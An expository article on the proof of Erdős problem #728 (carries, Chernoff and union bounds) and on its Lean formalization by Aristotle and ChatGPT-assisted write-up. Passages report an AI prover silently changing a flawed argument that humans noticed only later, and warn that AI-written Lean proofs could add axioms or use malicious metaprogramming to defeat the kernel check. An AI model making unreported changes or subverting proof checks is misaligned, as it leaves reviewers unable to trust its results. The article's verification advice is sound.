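In the example with m = 5 and k = 2, the number 21 has the prime factors 3 and 7. In base 3, 5 is written as 12 (one 3 and two 1s). Doubling the last digit gives 4, which is at least 3, so there is a carry. The next column is 1 + 1 plus the carry, which makes 3, so there is another. The two carries mean that 252 has two factors of 3, one more than divisibility by 21 requires. In base 7, 5 is a single digit, and 5 + 5 = 10 produces one carry, so 252 has exactly the one factor of 7 required.

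When m = 4, 15 does not divide 70 because 15 has a factor of 3 and 70 does not. In base 3, 4 is written as 11, and doubling it gives 22 without a carry, so 3 does not divide 70.

### One inequality for each prime

Kummer's theorem deals with "2m choose m". The other binomial coefficient, "m + k choose k", is the product of the k consecutive numbers m + 1, m + 2, …, m + k, divided by k!. By the paper's Lemma 4, the valuation of this coefficient for any prime p is at most the largest valuation among those k numbers.

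*Remarks on the middle binomial coefficient* gives a short proof of this. We set aside the number in the run with the most factors of p. For any power p^j that divides it, the run of k consecutive numbers has at most k/p^j multiples of p^j, rounded up. One of these is the number we set aside, so at most ⌊k/p^j⌋ are left. Summing over all j and applying Legendre's formula shows that the remaining numbers together have no more factors of p than k! has. Dividing by k! therefore cancels all their factors of p, leaving at most those of the number we set aside.

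For example, if m = 500,000 and k = 14, five of the numbers from 500,001 to 500,014 are multiples of 3.

| Number | Factors of 3 |
|---|---|
| 500,001 | 1 |
| 500,004 | 2 |
| 500,007 | 1 |
| 500,010 | 1 |
| 500,013 | 4 |

The product has nine factors of 3, and 14! has five, which leaves four. The number 500,013 also has four factors of 3, so the bound in Lemma 4 can't be improved in this case.

This step uses the extra factor (a + b − n)!, which equals k!. The earlier count of factors of 2 showed that the gap could not grow past a fixed multiple of log n without it. Once k! is included, only the highest power of 2 that divides any number in the run counts. For a typical run of k numbers, that power is not far from k itself, so its exponent is about the base-2 logarithm of k. When k is 1,000, this reduces the number of factors of 2 to account for from nearly 1,000 to about 10.

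After Lemma 4, it is enough to find an m for which, for every prime p,

the highest exponent of p in any of m + 1, …, m + k is at most the number of carries when doubling m in base p.

### Primes greater than 2k

If p is greater than 2k, this inequality holds for every m. Suppose p^j is the highest power of p dividing any number in the run, and that it divides m + i, where i is at most k. In base p, m + i then ends in j zeros. Subtracting i, which is less than half of p, gives m. The last digit becomes p − i and the other j − 1 zeros become p − 1, just as subtracting 3 from 5,000 in base 10 gives 4,997. All j digits are now more than half of p, so doubling m produces a carry at each of them, for at least j carries in total.

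The prime 7 in the first example works this way. In that example k = 2, so 7 is greater than 2k, and m + 2 = 7. The last digit of m in base 7 is therefore 7 − 2 = 5, which must produce a carry.

The argument extends an older proof that m + 1 always divides "2m choose m". The quotients are the Catalan numbers, including the 42 in the first row of the earlier table for n = 10. Pomerance explains that if m + 1 ends in j zeros in base p, then m ends in j copies of the digit p − 1, and each of those digits produces a carry. Since p − 1 is at least half of p for every prime, small primes cause no trouble when k is 1.

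For larger k, primes p up to 2k can cause trouble, because subtracting i from a number that ends in 0 in base p can leave a last digit too small to produce a carry when m is added to itself. With m = 4 and k = 2, for example, m + 2 is 6, which ends in 0 in base 3, but subtracting 2 leaves a last digit of only 1. Pomerance also proves that for every k other than 1, there are infinitely many m for which m + k does not divide "2m choose m". No argument can therefore work for every m, so the proof has to use carefully chosen values of m.

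### Primes up to 2k

The remaining primes are few and small. Let c be a number between C₁ and C₂, let M be large, and let k be c log M, rounded down. The goal is to find an m between M and 2M, so m is far larger than the primes up to 2k.

A typical m produces plenty of carries. Suppose M is 10^100 and k is 230, which is log M rounded down. There are 88 primes up to 460, the largest of which is 457. In base 2, m has about 333 digits, and about half of them are 1s, each of which carries. In base 3, it has about 210 digits, and about 70 of them are 2s, which also carry. In base 457, it has only 38 digits, but about 19 of them are big enough to carry. On the other side of the inequality, the exponents are usually around 8 for the prime 2, around 5 for 3, and 0 or 1 for 457.

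But an untypical m could fail for one of these primes, and then the divisibility fails too. The proof counts the m with unusually few carries for some small prime, then those with an unusually high power of such a prime in the run, and shows that together they make up only a tiny share of the numbers between M and 2M.

#### Too few carries

A digit is large if it is at least p/2. Doubling a large digit gives at least p, so it produces a carry even without one from the previous column. There are therefore at least as many carries as large digits. A smaller digit can also produce a carry if it receives one from the previous column, as the 1 did when we doubled 5 in base 3, but the proof does not use these extra carries.

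In base 2, half of the possible digits are large. For an odd prime p, the share is (p − 1)/(2p). This is 1/3 for p = 3, where only the digit 2 is large, and 2/5 for p = 5, and it approaches 1/2 as p grows.

If the digits of m were independent random choices, the number of large ones would behave like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a slightly biased coin. The lower digits are close enough to random for this comparison to work. In any run of p^L consecutive numbers, every combination of L final digits occurs exactly once. The numbers from M to 2M may not split evenly into such runs, so each combination occurs M/p^L times, give or take one. To make this error negligible, the proof requires p^L to be at most M^(1 − η) for a small positive η. With η = 1/10, it uses roughly the last nine tenths of the digits. The leading digits, which it leaves out, are less random because m must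 lie between M and 2M.

If a share θ of the possible digits are large, then the last L digits of a number include μ = θL large digits on average. The proof depends on how often a number has fewer than half that many. The Chernoff bound limits the probability that a sum of many independent random choices is far from its average. Kuszmaul (2025), in *A Simple and Combinatorial Approach to Proving Chernoff Bounds and Their Generalizations*, describes it as one of the most widely used tools in theoretical computer science. Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, gives a form in which the probability of getting at most (1 − δ)μ is no more than e^(−δ²μ/2). With δ = 1/2, the probability of getting at most half the average number of large digits is no more than e^(−μ/8).

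We can prove this case directly with what Mulzer calls the moment method. We give each combination of L digits a score that starts at 1 and halves with each large digit. Each digit multiplies the score by 1/2 with probability θ and by 1 otherwise, so the average score is (1 − θ/2)^L, which is at most e^(−μ/2). A combination with at most μ/2 large digits scores at least 2^(−μ/2), or about e^(−0.35μ). No score is negative, so the share of these combinations times 2^(−μ/2) can't exceed the average. Their share is therefore at most about e^(−0.15μ), slightly better than the bound we wanted.

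For the primes in question, μ is at least a fixed multiple of log M / log log M, so e^(−μ/8) shrinks faster than any fixed power of log M as M grows. There are fewer than 2k small primes, and 2k is only a multiple of log M, so the share of m with too few large digits for at least one of these primes still tends to zero.

#### Spikes

The inequality could also fail if one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. Sothanaphan calls this a spike. For example, if p = 2 and one of the numbers is a multiple of 2^300, the inequality would need 300 carries to hold.

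A spike at p means that some number in the run is a multiple of p^J, where J is log k / log p, rounded up, plus a safety margin t. So p^J is at least k × p^t. For each of the k possible values of i, about one m in every p^J has m + i divisible by p^J. The share of m with a spike at p is therefore at most about k/p^J, which is no more than 1/p^t, and so no more than 1/2^t.

Adding this up over fewer than 2k primes gives a share below 2k/2^t. The safety margin must be large enough to make this share small, but small enough that m still has enough carries to cover any power below the spike level. In the paper, t grows very slowly, in proportion to log log M. If t is 10 log log M, rounded up, then 2^t is at least about the seventh power of log M, while k is only a multiple of log M. The share of m with a spike therefore also tends to zero.

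(There is a small rounding error here too, since the number of m for each i can exceed M/p^J by one. Over all i and all the small primes, this adds fewer than 2k² numbers, which is nothing compared with M.)

#### Finding a good m

The proof adds up the shares of numbers that fail each test. By the union bound, the share that fails at least one test is never more than this sum. Once the sum is below 100%, at least one m between M and 2M has no spikes and enough large digits for every prime up to 2k. The abstract describes such an m as "carry-rich but spike-free".

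The union bound also avoids the difficult question of whether the digits of m in one base are related to its digits in another. Even if they are, the sum of the shares is still an upper limit. Other problems about the middle binomial coefficient don't allow this shortcut. Ronald Graham, one of the four mathematicians who posed #728, offered $1,000 for settling whether infinitely many of these coefficients are divisible by none of 3, 5 and 7. That would require numbers with no carries in any of the three bases. Pomerance gives a rough argument that there should be infinitely many, but it assumes that the digits in the three bases are independent. The union bound doesn't help there because the numbers Graham wanted are themselves the rare exceptions.

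It remains to check that these large digits produce enough carries. A good m has more than μ/2 carries in base p, and no number in its run is divisible by p^J, so the inequality holds if μ/2 is at least J. Lemma 7 of the paper shows that this is true for all large enough M. Multiplied by log p, μ/2 becomes a constant multiple of log M, while J becomes at most a constant multiple of (log log M)², which grows more slowly.

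Every prime now satisfies the condition, so "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m". We also need k to lie between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Since n = 2m is between 2M and 4M, log n exceeds log M by at most log 4, about 1.4. The ratio of k to log n therefore tends to c, which lies strictly between C₁ and C₂. Repeating the argument for larger and larger M gives infinitely many triples and completes the proof.

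Most of the steps are standard. Legendre's formula and Kummer's theorem are the usual way to study prime factors of binomial coefficients, and the Chernoff and union bounds are routine in arguments about random choices. Pomerance's article already contains the argument for primes above 2k and the comparison of large digits to coin tosses. The proof combines these tools to handle the small primes, where a single m has to pass the tests for carries and spikes in every prime base up to 2k, while k grows with m. Lemma 4 makes this possible for any multiple of log n, because it leaves only one high power to control for each prime.

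### How large do the numbers have to be?

The proof guarantees a solution only when M is very large. With η = 1/10, and with t = 10 log log M and k = log M rounded to whole numbers as above, the comparison between μ/2 and J first holds for every small prime when M has about 1,400 digits. The comparison is hardest to satisfy for the largest of these primes, close to 2k, because m has the fewest digits in that base.

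At that size the counting easily works. There are about 840 primes up to 2k, and the bounds on the share of m with too few large digits add up to less than one in a million. But the method fails for the 100-digit example, where M was 10^100. The Chernoff bound for the prime 457 alone is about 13%, and the bounds for all 88 primes add up to well over 100%, so they don't rule out that every m has too few large digits for some prime. The safety margin t is 55, although m has only 38 digits in base 457.

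The figure of 1,400 digits depends on the constants. A smaller safety margin and the slightly better bound from the scoring argument reduce it to about 300 digits. The proof doesn't need this reduction, because the theorem requires only that there be infinitely many solutions, wherever they start.

Actual solutions appear much earlier. With m = 500,000 and k = 14 again, n is 1,000,000, a is 500,014 and b is 500,000. The gap of 14 is just above log n, which is about 13.8. The argument for large primes covers every prime above 28, which leaves nine to check.

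| Prime | Carries when doubling 500,000 | Highest exponent in 500,001 to 500,014 | Exponent in "500,014 choose 14" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The divisibility holds because no entry in the last column is greater than the number of carries. But this m fails the inequality from Lemma 4, which the proof requires, at the prime 5. In base 5, 500,000 is 112000000, and doubling it gives 224000000 with no carries, while both 500,005 and 500,010 are multiples of 5. These two factors of 5 don't prevent divisibility because they cancel with the two in 14!. Lemma 4 gives only an upper limit on what remains after dividing by k!, so the inequality excludes some values of m that work. The proof still succeeds because almost all large m pass this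 stricter test.

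## What does the computer check guarantee?

Someone reading the proof in prose has to check its rounding errors, its sums over primes and its claims about "large enough" M. In the Lean version, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks them. The kernel accepts a theorem only if its proof follows from definitions, theorems already proved, and axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. The check doesn't cover GPT-5.2 Pro's argument, the paper's prose or anyone's judgment of what Erdős meant.

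### How Aristotle turns an argument into Lean

An unfinished Lean proof has a list of goals, the statements still to be proved. Commands called tactics change this list. For example, a tactic could split a claim about every prime p into two goals, one for p up to 2k and one for larger p. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

Aristotle's language model can usually suggest many tactics at each point, so the system has to choose where to search. One working tactic is enough to prove a goal, provided that every goal it leaves can also be proved. The Harmonic Team explain in *Aristotle* that their system therefore picks the most promising tactic and then turns to the hardest goal that tactic leaves. If that goal can't be proved, work on the easier ones would be wasted.

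When a user supplies an informal argument, Aristotle includes it in the model's prompt along with the current goals and the steps so far. The argument is only a guide, because the search accepts any valid proof of the target theorem. But when a training problem came with an informal proof, Harmonic encouraged the model to stay close to it by using an automated judge to filter out Lean proofs that strayed.

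This design lets Aristotle repair mistakes. For each goal, the search can also try to prove the negation, so it can drop a step it proves false. When Aristotle revises its lemmas after a failed attempt, it prompts the model to consider both whether the strategy was wrong and whether the steps were too large. The target theorem stays the same throughout, so a bad lemma can waste computing time but can't lead to a false result.

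The Decoder doesn't identify the minor errors that Aristotle reportedly fixed in GPT-5.2 Pro's argument for #728. Aristotle's changes are much better documented for a later problem.

### A repair that went unnoticed

In *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples* (March 2026), van Doorn, Li and Tang described using ChatGPT and Aristotle to solve #650. The problem concerns a set of m whole numbers and an interval twice as long as the largest of them. The question is how many of the numbers we can always match with different multiples of themselves in the interval. The answer is the smaller of m and 2√m rounded up.

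GPT-5.4 Pro drafted the proof and Aristotle completed it in Lean. One part of the proof assigns each number a pair of its multiples, one from each half of the interval. The argument works only if no two numbers get the same pair. In one special case, ChatGPT's rule for choosing the pairs didn't guarantee this.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the set contains 3, 6 and 15, and the interval runs from 0 to 30. In the special case, the proof reserves the midpoint, 15, for the largest number. The nearest multiples of 6 on either side are 12 and 18. With 15 taken, these are also the nearest multiples of 3, so 3 and 6 would be assigned the same pair. The rule in the final proof avoids this by assigning 9 and 21 to 3.

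The three mathematicians noticed the flaw in ChatGPT's draft only after Aristotle had finished. This worried and confused them, because Lean had already accepted the proof. To find out what had happened, they had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics. Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked, and they used that rule in their paper. The Lean file has 1,116 lines and 42 lemmas, so the change was easy to miss.

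Lean's acceptance of a proof is poor evidence that the informal argument behind it was correct. Aristotle could have changed the argument for #728 while formalizing it, and the theorem would still be proved.

### The formal statement, clause by clause

Google DeepMind's page on #728 gives the formal statement and credits Alexeev with formalizing the result using Aristotle. The statement is that for every sufficiently small positive ε, every positive C and every C′ greater than C, there are whole numbers a, b and n that meet five conditions.

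| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| n > 0 | Excludes n = 0, which has no logarithm |
| a > εn and b > εn | Makes a and b each a substantial fraction of n |
| a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! | Gives the divisibility that Erdős asked about |
| a + b > n + C log n | Makes the gap larger than C log n |
| a + b < n + C′ log n | Makes the gap smaller than C′ log n |

Readers who don't know Lean could misread the third condition. Subtraction of whole numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 5 − 10 is 0. If a = 2, b = 3 and n = 10, Lean evaluates (a + b − n)! as 0!, which is 1, and the divisibility holds because 2! × 3! = 12 divides 10!. The fourth condition excludes this solution, which has nothing to do with the problem, by requiring a + b to be greater than n.

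The last condition excludes the trivial solutions described earlier when n is large. In each of them, a or b is at least n − 1. If b is, the gap is at least a − 1, which is more than εn − 1. But the gap must be less than C′ log n, which grows much more slowly than εn. The same argument works if a is at least n − 1. With ε = 0.01 and C′ = 2, none of these solutions is possible once n is above about 1,600.

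The statement still allows some trivial solutions with small n. For example, a = b = n = 10 meets all five conditions when C is 1 and C′ is 100. The statement also requires only one triple for each pair of constants, while the paper's theorem is about infinitely many. Neither point is a problem, because the statement has to hold for every pair of constants.

To see why, we can fix ε and split the window from C = 1 to C′ = 2 into ten smaller ones: 1 to 1.1, 1.1 to 1.2, and so on. For each small window, the statement gives a triple whose gap, divided by log n, lies inside it. (We can divide by log n because n can't be 1. If it were, log n would be 0 and the last two conditions would contradict each other.) The windows don't overlap, so the ten triples are all different. We can split the original window into as many parts as we like, so there are infinitely many triples.

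For each n, only finitely many pairs (a, b) have a sum below n + 2 log n. So the infinitely many triples must include ones with n as large as we like, far beyond the range of the trivial solutions.

The formal statement has no separate condition that a and b are at most (1 − ε)n. With gaps this small, the lower limits on a and b already keep both a fixed proportion below n once n is large.

The paper's theorem is slightly stronger than this formal statement because it allows any ε below 1/2, not just sufficiently small ε. The stronger version follows from the construction in the proof, but not from the formal statement alone.

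### How a formal proof can mislead

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. A misformalization is a mistake about what the statement means. If someone had put the site's original wording of #728 into Lean, a short, valid proof using a = b = n would have passed the check without answering the question people cared about.

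Specialists therefore check the formal statement first. In November 2025, news spread that Aristotle had proved another Erdős problem, #124, in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, replied in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right before everyone went "crazy". He suspected that there was an issue with it.

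*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues for Lean because it reduces the human job to this one comparison. As AI systems produce more advanced arguments, experts won't be able to check them all by reading. Comparing two statements is usually far less work than checking a long proof, but it still requires someone who understands both Lean and the problem. For #728, it also required the forum's work on what Erdős had meant.

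Misformalization is a bigger risk in longer projects, because a mistake in an early definition or lemma can affect everything built on it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, used a team of AI agents to formalize two recent papers on Erdős problems. Aristotle had failed on both after tens of hours. Before the other agents start proving anything, one agent compares each target theorem in Lean with the intended statement to catch what Zhang and colleagues call "a valid but wrong theorem". This agent isn't allowed to edit the file.

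A proof can also mislead by adding axioms. Lean has three standard ones, and The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that adding false or contradictory ones undermines the proofs that rely on them. In the most blatant case, a file could declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem. Any use of "sorry", the marker for a missing proof, also appears in this list, even if it is hidden in an earlier lemma.

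Tao warned about both problems in February 2026, shortly before many people were expected to announce AI proofs in a public challenge. He wrote that an AI-written Lean proof that no Lean expert has supervised can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if it adds axioms or has a subtle error in the statement. He considered such errors a particular risk when AI also writes the statement. He also mentioned malicious metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can interfere with the check.

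The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, whatever the user's intentions. For the most serious cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. The tool then builds the proof in an isolated environment, checks it again with the kernel and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file. One still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the tool itself and the person who wrote the statement.

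Neither Sothanaphan nor Google DeepMind mentions using comparator for #728. The omission would be more serious if the Lean file were the only evidence, but the paper also gives a proof that a number theorist can follow without Lean. It seems very unlikely that the Lean proof and this fairly short argument, built from standard tools, both contain undetected flaws.

### Alexeev's file and the paper's account of it

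On January 6, Alexeev had Aristotle produce a simplified proof, the file `Erdos728b.lean`. In the January 27 version of the paper, Sothanaphan includes a table matching each of the paper's 14 main lemmas to the corresponding part of the file. Five of the entries show how much a lemma can differ from its counterpart in the file.

| Step in the paper | Where it appears in the Lean file |
|---|---|
| Kummer's theorem | `padicValNat_choose`, already in Mathlib |
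| Lemma 4, on the factors of p in the run | Inside the proof of `lemma_small_primes_good` |
| Primes greater than 2k | `lemma_p_gt_2k` |
| Chernoff bound | `lemma_chernoff_inequality` and `lemma_chernoff_binomial` |
| Existence of a good m | `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c` |

The file then uses the last of these to prove its final theorem, `erdos_728_fc`. The "fc" presumably stands for Formal Conjectures, the collection that contains Google DeepMind's formal statement.

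Sothanaphan could cite the Chernoff bound in one line as a standard result, but the Lean file has to prove it. It does so using several smaller lemmas, whose names suggest an argument much like the scoring method described earlier. The paper's proof never uses its ninth lemma, which Sothanaphan kept because the Lean file depends on it. So the paper follows the file's general argument without translating it line by line.

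The kernel can't check this correspondence, because the table and the prose aren't part of the code. Sothanaphan reports checking everything by hand, to roughly the standard he would apply to his own journal submission. This can find errors in the mathematics, but someone also has to read the Lean code to confirm that the prose and the table match it. He doesn't mention a separate check against the code.

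Even where the paper's mathematics is correct, it can leave out steps that Lean would require. In the proof of Lemma 4, for example, Sothanaphan lets p^J be the largest power of p that is no greater than k. His final addition works only if one of the k numbers in the run is a multiple of p^J. One always is, because the run contains at least p^J consecutive whole numbers. With k = 14 and p = 3, the run must contain a multiple of 9. The paper doesn't mention this step, and most mathematicians would fill it in without noticing, but a Lean proof that followed the same route would have to include it.

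## How was the paper written, and what did the human author change?

Sothanaphan wrote the paper because he expected people to want to know how complex and new the proof was. Mathematicians often learn as much from the tools someone invents for a proof as from the theorem itself. Physics World gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, a simple statement about powers of whole numbers. Andrew Wiles won the 2016 Abel Prize for the many new tools he developed to prove it. Few people could have told from Alexeev's code whether the proof of #728 contained any new tools.

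### From code to prose

Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable proof from Alexeev's simplified Lean file, improved the presentation over many drafts and added the relevant literature. According to his references, he consulted the Lean file and the site on January 10. He posted the first version two days later.

The Decoder reports that several others on the forum also used different AI tools to put the proof into ordinary language, fill in gaps and connect it to earlier research. Tao found the early results clunky, but thought that a few rounds of cleaning up brought the text "within ballpark of an acceptable standard for a research paper".

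ChatGPT and Sothanaphan started with a computer-checked Lean proof and had to find the idea behind it, whereas mathematicians usually start with an idea and work out the details afterwards. This is hard because, in a Lean file, a lemma about a rounding error looks much like the lemma that makes the theorem possible. For #650, van Doorn and colleagues also translated Lean back into prose, but they already had a draft of the argument and only needed to find out how Aristotle had repaired it.

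Sothanaphan wrote in the forum that ChatGPT's proofs had too much detail and its commentary missed what mattered. He also had to correct its descriptions of the literature. The drafts were harder to fix because they looked right at a glance, so he couldn't use poor writing to find mathematical errors. He declined to recommend this process as a standard way to write papers.

The finished paper is terse in places, perhaps because he cut so much. His whole proof of Lemma 1, which turns the factorials into binomial coefficients, is the word "Immediate". But some unnecessary detail remains. In Lemma 7, for example, he proves that a typical number of carries exceeds the number needed by at least 3, but he never uses the extra 3.

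A comment in the introduction also puts the emphasis in the wrong place, crediting k! with the ability to "dominate sporadic p-adic contributions" from the numbers m + 1, …, m + k. k! instead cancels the regular contributions, the factors of p that any run of k numbers must contain. In the earlier example with the prime 3, 14! cancelled five of the nine factors in the run, leaving the four in 500,013. Those four are the sporadic contributions, which the proof handles by choosing an m with enough carries. Sothanaphan explains this correctly in a remark a few pages later. The paper doesn't show whether he or ChatGPT wrote the sentence in the introduction.

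Most of the paper's context is in its section on earlier work. KoishiChan had searched the literature, and Tao found further papers and suggested ideas. Sothanaphan contrasts the "carry-rich" numbers in this proof with the "carry-poor" ones that several mathematicians, including Bloom, have constructed for related problems. This comparison helps number theorists see how the argument relates to earlier work, and even a perfect translation of the Lean proof wouldn't have included it.

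### How much of the text is ChatGPT's?

Sothanaphan writes in the first appendix, after the references, that "a large fraction of the words were penned by ChatGPT". People who read only the abstract will learn that AI produced the proof, but not that it also wrote much of the paper, because he says there only that "we translate" the Lean proof into informal mathematics. ChatGPT isn't among the eight forum participants he thanks.

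The disclosure is otherwise useful because he links to the conversation in which he and ChatGPT produced the drafts. He then made "significant rewrites in various places", so none of those drafts is the final text. Someone would have to compare the paper with the drafts line by line to find out which sentences are his.

He links to two more conversations in the last appendix, where ChatGPT did more than explain a proof that already existed.

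| Conversation | What came out of it | Does Alexeev's Lean file prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writeup | Drafts of the readable proof | Yes, although Lean hasn't checked the prose |
| Effective bounds | A stronger theorem with explicit constants | No |
| Optimality | A proof that one constant is the best possible, and a rough argument that another is | No |

Sothanaphan says that he derived the stronger theorem in conversation with ChatGPT, which drafted it, and that he then edited and checked the result. Lean had already accepted a proof of the main theorem, but his own check is the only one he reports for the last appendix, so Lean's verification is not a reason to trust that appendix. He notes that the constants match those in Pomerance's note, which makes a serious mistake less likely.

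### The condition missing from the first version

In the January 12 version, Sothanaphan misstated the main theorem. Theorem 1 was that infinitely many triples satisfy the divisibility condition with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, but it had no limits on a and b. This meant that a = n and b = k was always a solution, with a gap of k. For example, if n = 1,000,000, then a = n and b = 20 give a gap of 20, which lies between log n and 2 log n. The theorem as stated therefore had a one-line proof, using the same trivial solutions that the forum had reworded the problem to exclude.

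In the second version, on January 13, he restored the condition that a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n. This did not affect the proof, because the triples it constructs already satisfied the condition. In the January 27 version, he still leaves readers to check this.

He seems to have left the condition out on purpose. In the introduction he mentions limiting a and b as a way to exclude easy solutions, and adds that the construction satisfies a much stronger condition, "but Theorem 1 below only records the size of k". That was true of the first version, but the sentence is still in the January 27 version, where it is false. So he, or ChatGPT, had worked out that the problem needed such a condition and that the proof satisfied it, but missed that the theorem was trivial without it.

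The Lean proof probably already had the condition, since its last theorem appears to be Google DeepMind's formal statement. If so, the computer checked a stronger theorem than the one in the paper, and ChatGPT and Sothanaphan left out the condition when they turned the code into prose.

Checking every step by hand wouldn't necessarily have caught this, because the lemmas were correct and proved Theorem 1 as he had stated it. To find the problem, somebody had to compare the theorem with the question it was supposed to answer, as they would with a formal statement in Lean. Sothanaphan's assurance that he checked everything manually is therefore better evidence that the steps of the proof are correct than that the sentences around them are.

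### Slips that survived the revisions

At least two other slips were still in the paper on January 27. One is in the description of Erdős's 1968 problem, which requires a!b! to divide n! without the extra factor k!. Sothanaphan calls this "the case k = 0". But k is the gap between a + b and n, so if k is 0, then a + b = n and a!b! always divides n!. For example, 5!/(2!3!) = 10. Erdős's condition left out the factor k! but let the gap be any size. The mistake is easy to miss because 0! is 1, so setting k to 0 does remove the extra factor.

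The other is in the paper's figure, for which ChatGPT provided part of the plotting code. The figure compares the exponent of a prime in "m + k choose k" with the number of carries when doubling m, for k = 10 and m from 1,000 to 2,000, with one plot for the prime 2 and another for 13. The unsmoothed plots were too dense to read easily, so Sothanaphan averaged each curve over 25 values of m.

For the prime 2 and k = 10, the exponent is greater than the number of carries only when m + 10 is a power of 2. Between 1,000 and 2,000 this happens only at m = 1,014, where "1,024 choose 10" has nine factors of 2 and "2,028 choose 1,014" has only eight, so the first can't divide the second. Because the plot shows averages, it accurately represents how a typical m behaves but hides exceptions like 1,014, which make the proof difficult.

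Neither slip affects the theorem. A referee would probably have caught the first. Lean could not have detected either one, because they are not in the code.

### What the later versions added

The January 15 version probably ended after the second appendix, since the main text and first two appendices of the January 27 version take up about 14 pages, the length of the whole earlier version. The first appendix is the story of the proof. In the second, Sothanaphan compares the result with Pomerance's note and the solutions to #729 and #401.

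The appendix on effective bounds almost certainly came later. The links to the three ChatGPT conversations appear to begin with a timestamp, which would date the first to January 9 and the other two to January 16 and 18. So the paper grew in about two weeks from an explanation of one Lean file into a longer work with results that aren't in that file.

### Tao's case for rapid rewriting

In his posts about #728, Tao wrote that he found the new ability to "rapidly write and rewrite expositions" more interesting than the solution. Even one readable manuscript usually takes a long time to write. After that, he explained, authors mostly make local changes, such as correcting the proof of a single lemma when a referee objects to it. They tend to avoid reorganizing a whole paper because it takes a lot of work and could add new errors. With AI, even someone who didn't come up with the argument can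 quickly rewrite the whole text.

Tao imagined that a paper could have many secondary versions, written by AI and somewhat looser, with each reader choosing the level of rigor and precision they want. For #728, a student might ask for Kummer's theorem with many worked examples, while a specialist might want only Lemma 4 and the counting argument.

He still wanted one official paper, held to the highest standards of writing, and he preferred people to write most of its essential parts. He could see a case for leaving routine proofs to a mixture of AI-generated text and Lean code. It is hard to say whether Sothanaphan's paper meets this standard. Sothanaphan heavily rewrote parts of it but doesn't say whether they include the explanation of the main idea. The misleading comment about k! is in the introduction, where a human author's judgment is most useful.

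Tao's proposal also relies on proof assistants such as Lean to verify the informal arguments that AI writes. For #728, the verification came before the prose, and Sothanaphan doesn't report that anyone formalized the prose afterwards. Any new version that ChatGPT wrote could explain the proof badly, so someone would have to read it or formalize it separately. That check matters less for a secondary version that a student uses to get the general idea than for a paper that other mathematicians cite.

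### Who will read it?

AI has made papers much faster to write but not much faster to read. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background are increasingly posting papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI generated and checked the proof and wrote the text. He said no human has read these papers or is going to read them.

The paper on #728 is short, its main theorem has a Lean proof, and a named person says he has checked the paper and invites corrections. At least one expert, Pomerance, has read it and cites it.

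OpenAI took a different approach with its solution to the problem about distances between points in the plane. Quanta reports that the paper with the original proof listed "OpenAI" as its author. A companion paper included comments on the proof from nine leading mathematicians and a streamlined human version of the result. This is close to what Tao had in mind for an official paper, but only a famous problem is likely to attract nine such readers.

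Most AI proofs will have to compete for readers. After the solution to #1196 in April, Tao wrote that mathematics was moving from an era of "proof scarcity" to one of "proof abundance", and that people could no longer verify and digest proofs as fast as AI generated them. The Erdős problem community had a backlog of nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions awaiting assessment, up from one or two at most. A clear writeup would help the people working through that backlog, but a fluent one that nobody has checked could waste more of their time than a clumsy one, because its errors would be harder to spot.

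Wouter van Doorn, one of the three mathematicians who solved #650, told Quanta Magazine that when a language model gives him an idea, he digests it, then tries to simplify and generalize it. He thinks AI is better at mathematics than he is, but he finds the proofs he writes simpler and easier to read than ChatGPT's. Sothanaphan did some of this too. In the second appendix, he extracts a general theorem from the proof of #728 and uses it to solve #729 and #401, which makes it much easier to see what the three problems have in common.

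## How new was the proof?

Nobody has found an earlier solution to #728. An AI-powered literature search found none in December 2025, and KoishiChan found none in January, after the AI proof. The December search was done before the forum had settled the wording, so it could cover only the vague version of the question. KoishiChan's search is better evidence, because by then people knew exactly what a solution had to prove. As Sothanaphan points out, though, no search can rule out a solution that nobody has noticed.

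An earlier solution would have been easy to overlook, since it could be a theorem about binomial coefficients in a paper that never mentions Erdős's question. Tao wrote in his January announcement that the result was new as far as anyone knew, "although similar results proven by similar methods were located".

### The closest earlier results

The closest results are about what divides the middle binomial coefficient, "2m choose m". In the table, "almost all" means that the share of suitable values of m among the numbers up to x tends to 100% as x grows (asymptotic density 1).

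| Result | What divides "2m choose m" | Size of k | Which m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to Erdős's 1968 problem | The product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) | A small multiple of log m | Almost all |
| 2015 theorem | The single number m + k | Fixed | Almost all |
| 2015 remark | The product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) | Fixed, or growing slowly | Almost all |
| Theorem 1 on #728 | "m + k choose k" | Any chosen multiple of log m | Infinitely many |

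The first row means that #728 already had a published answer for small C before Erdős and his co-authors asked it. When k is more than 1, m + k doesn't always divide "2m choose m", but Pomerance showed in 2015 that it nearly always does. He described his results as "not particularly deep", though apparently new. Ford and Konyagin call his proof "a simple argument" in *Divisibility of the Central Binomial Coefficient (2n choose n)* (2019).

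Sothanaphan says the proof of #728 goes beyond Pomerance's in two ways. It lets k grow in proportion to log m, and it uses the divisor "m + k choose k" instead of m + k. The change of divisor is much more important.

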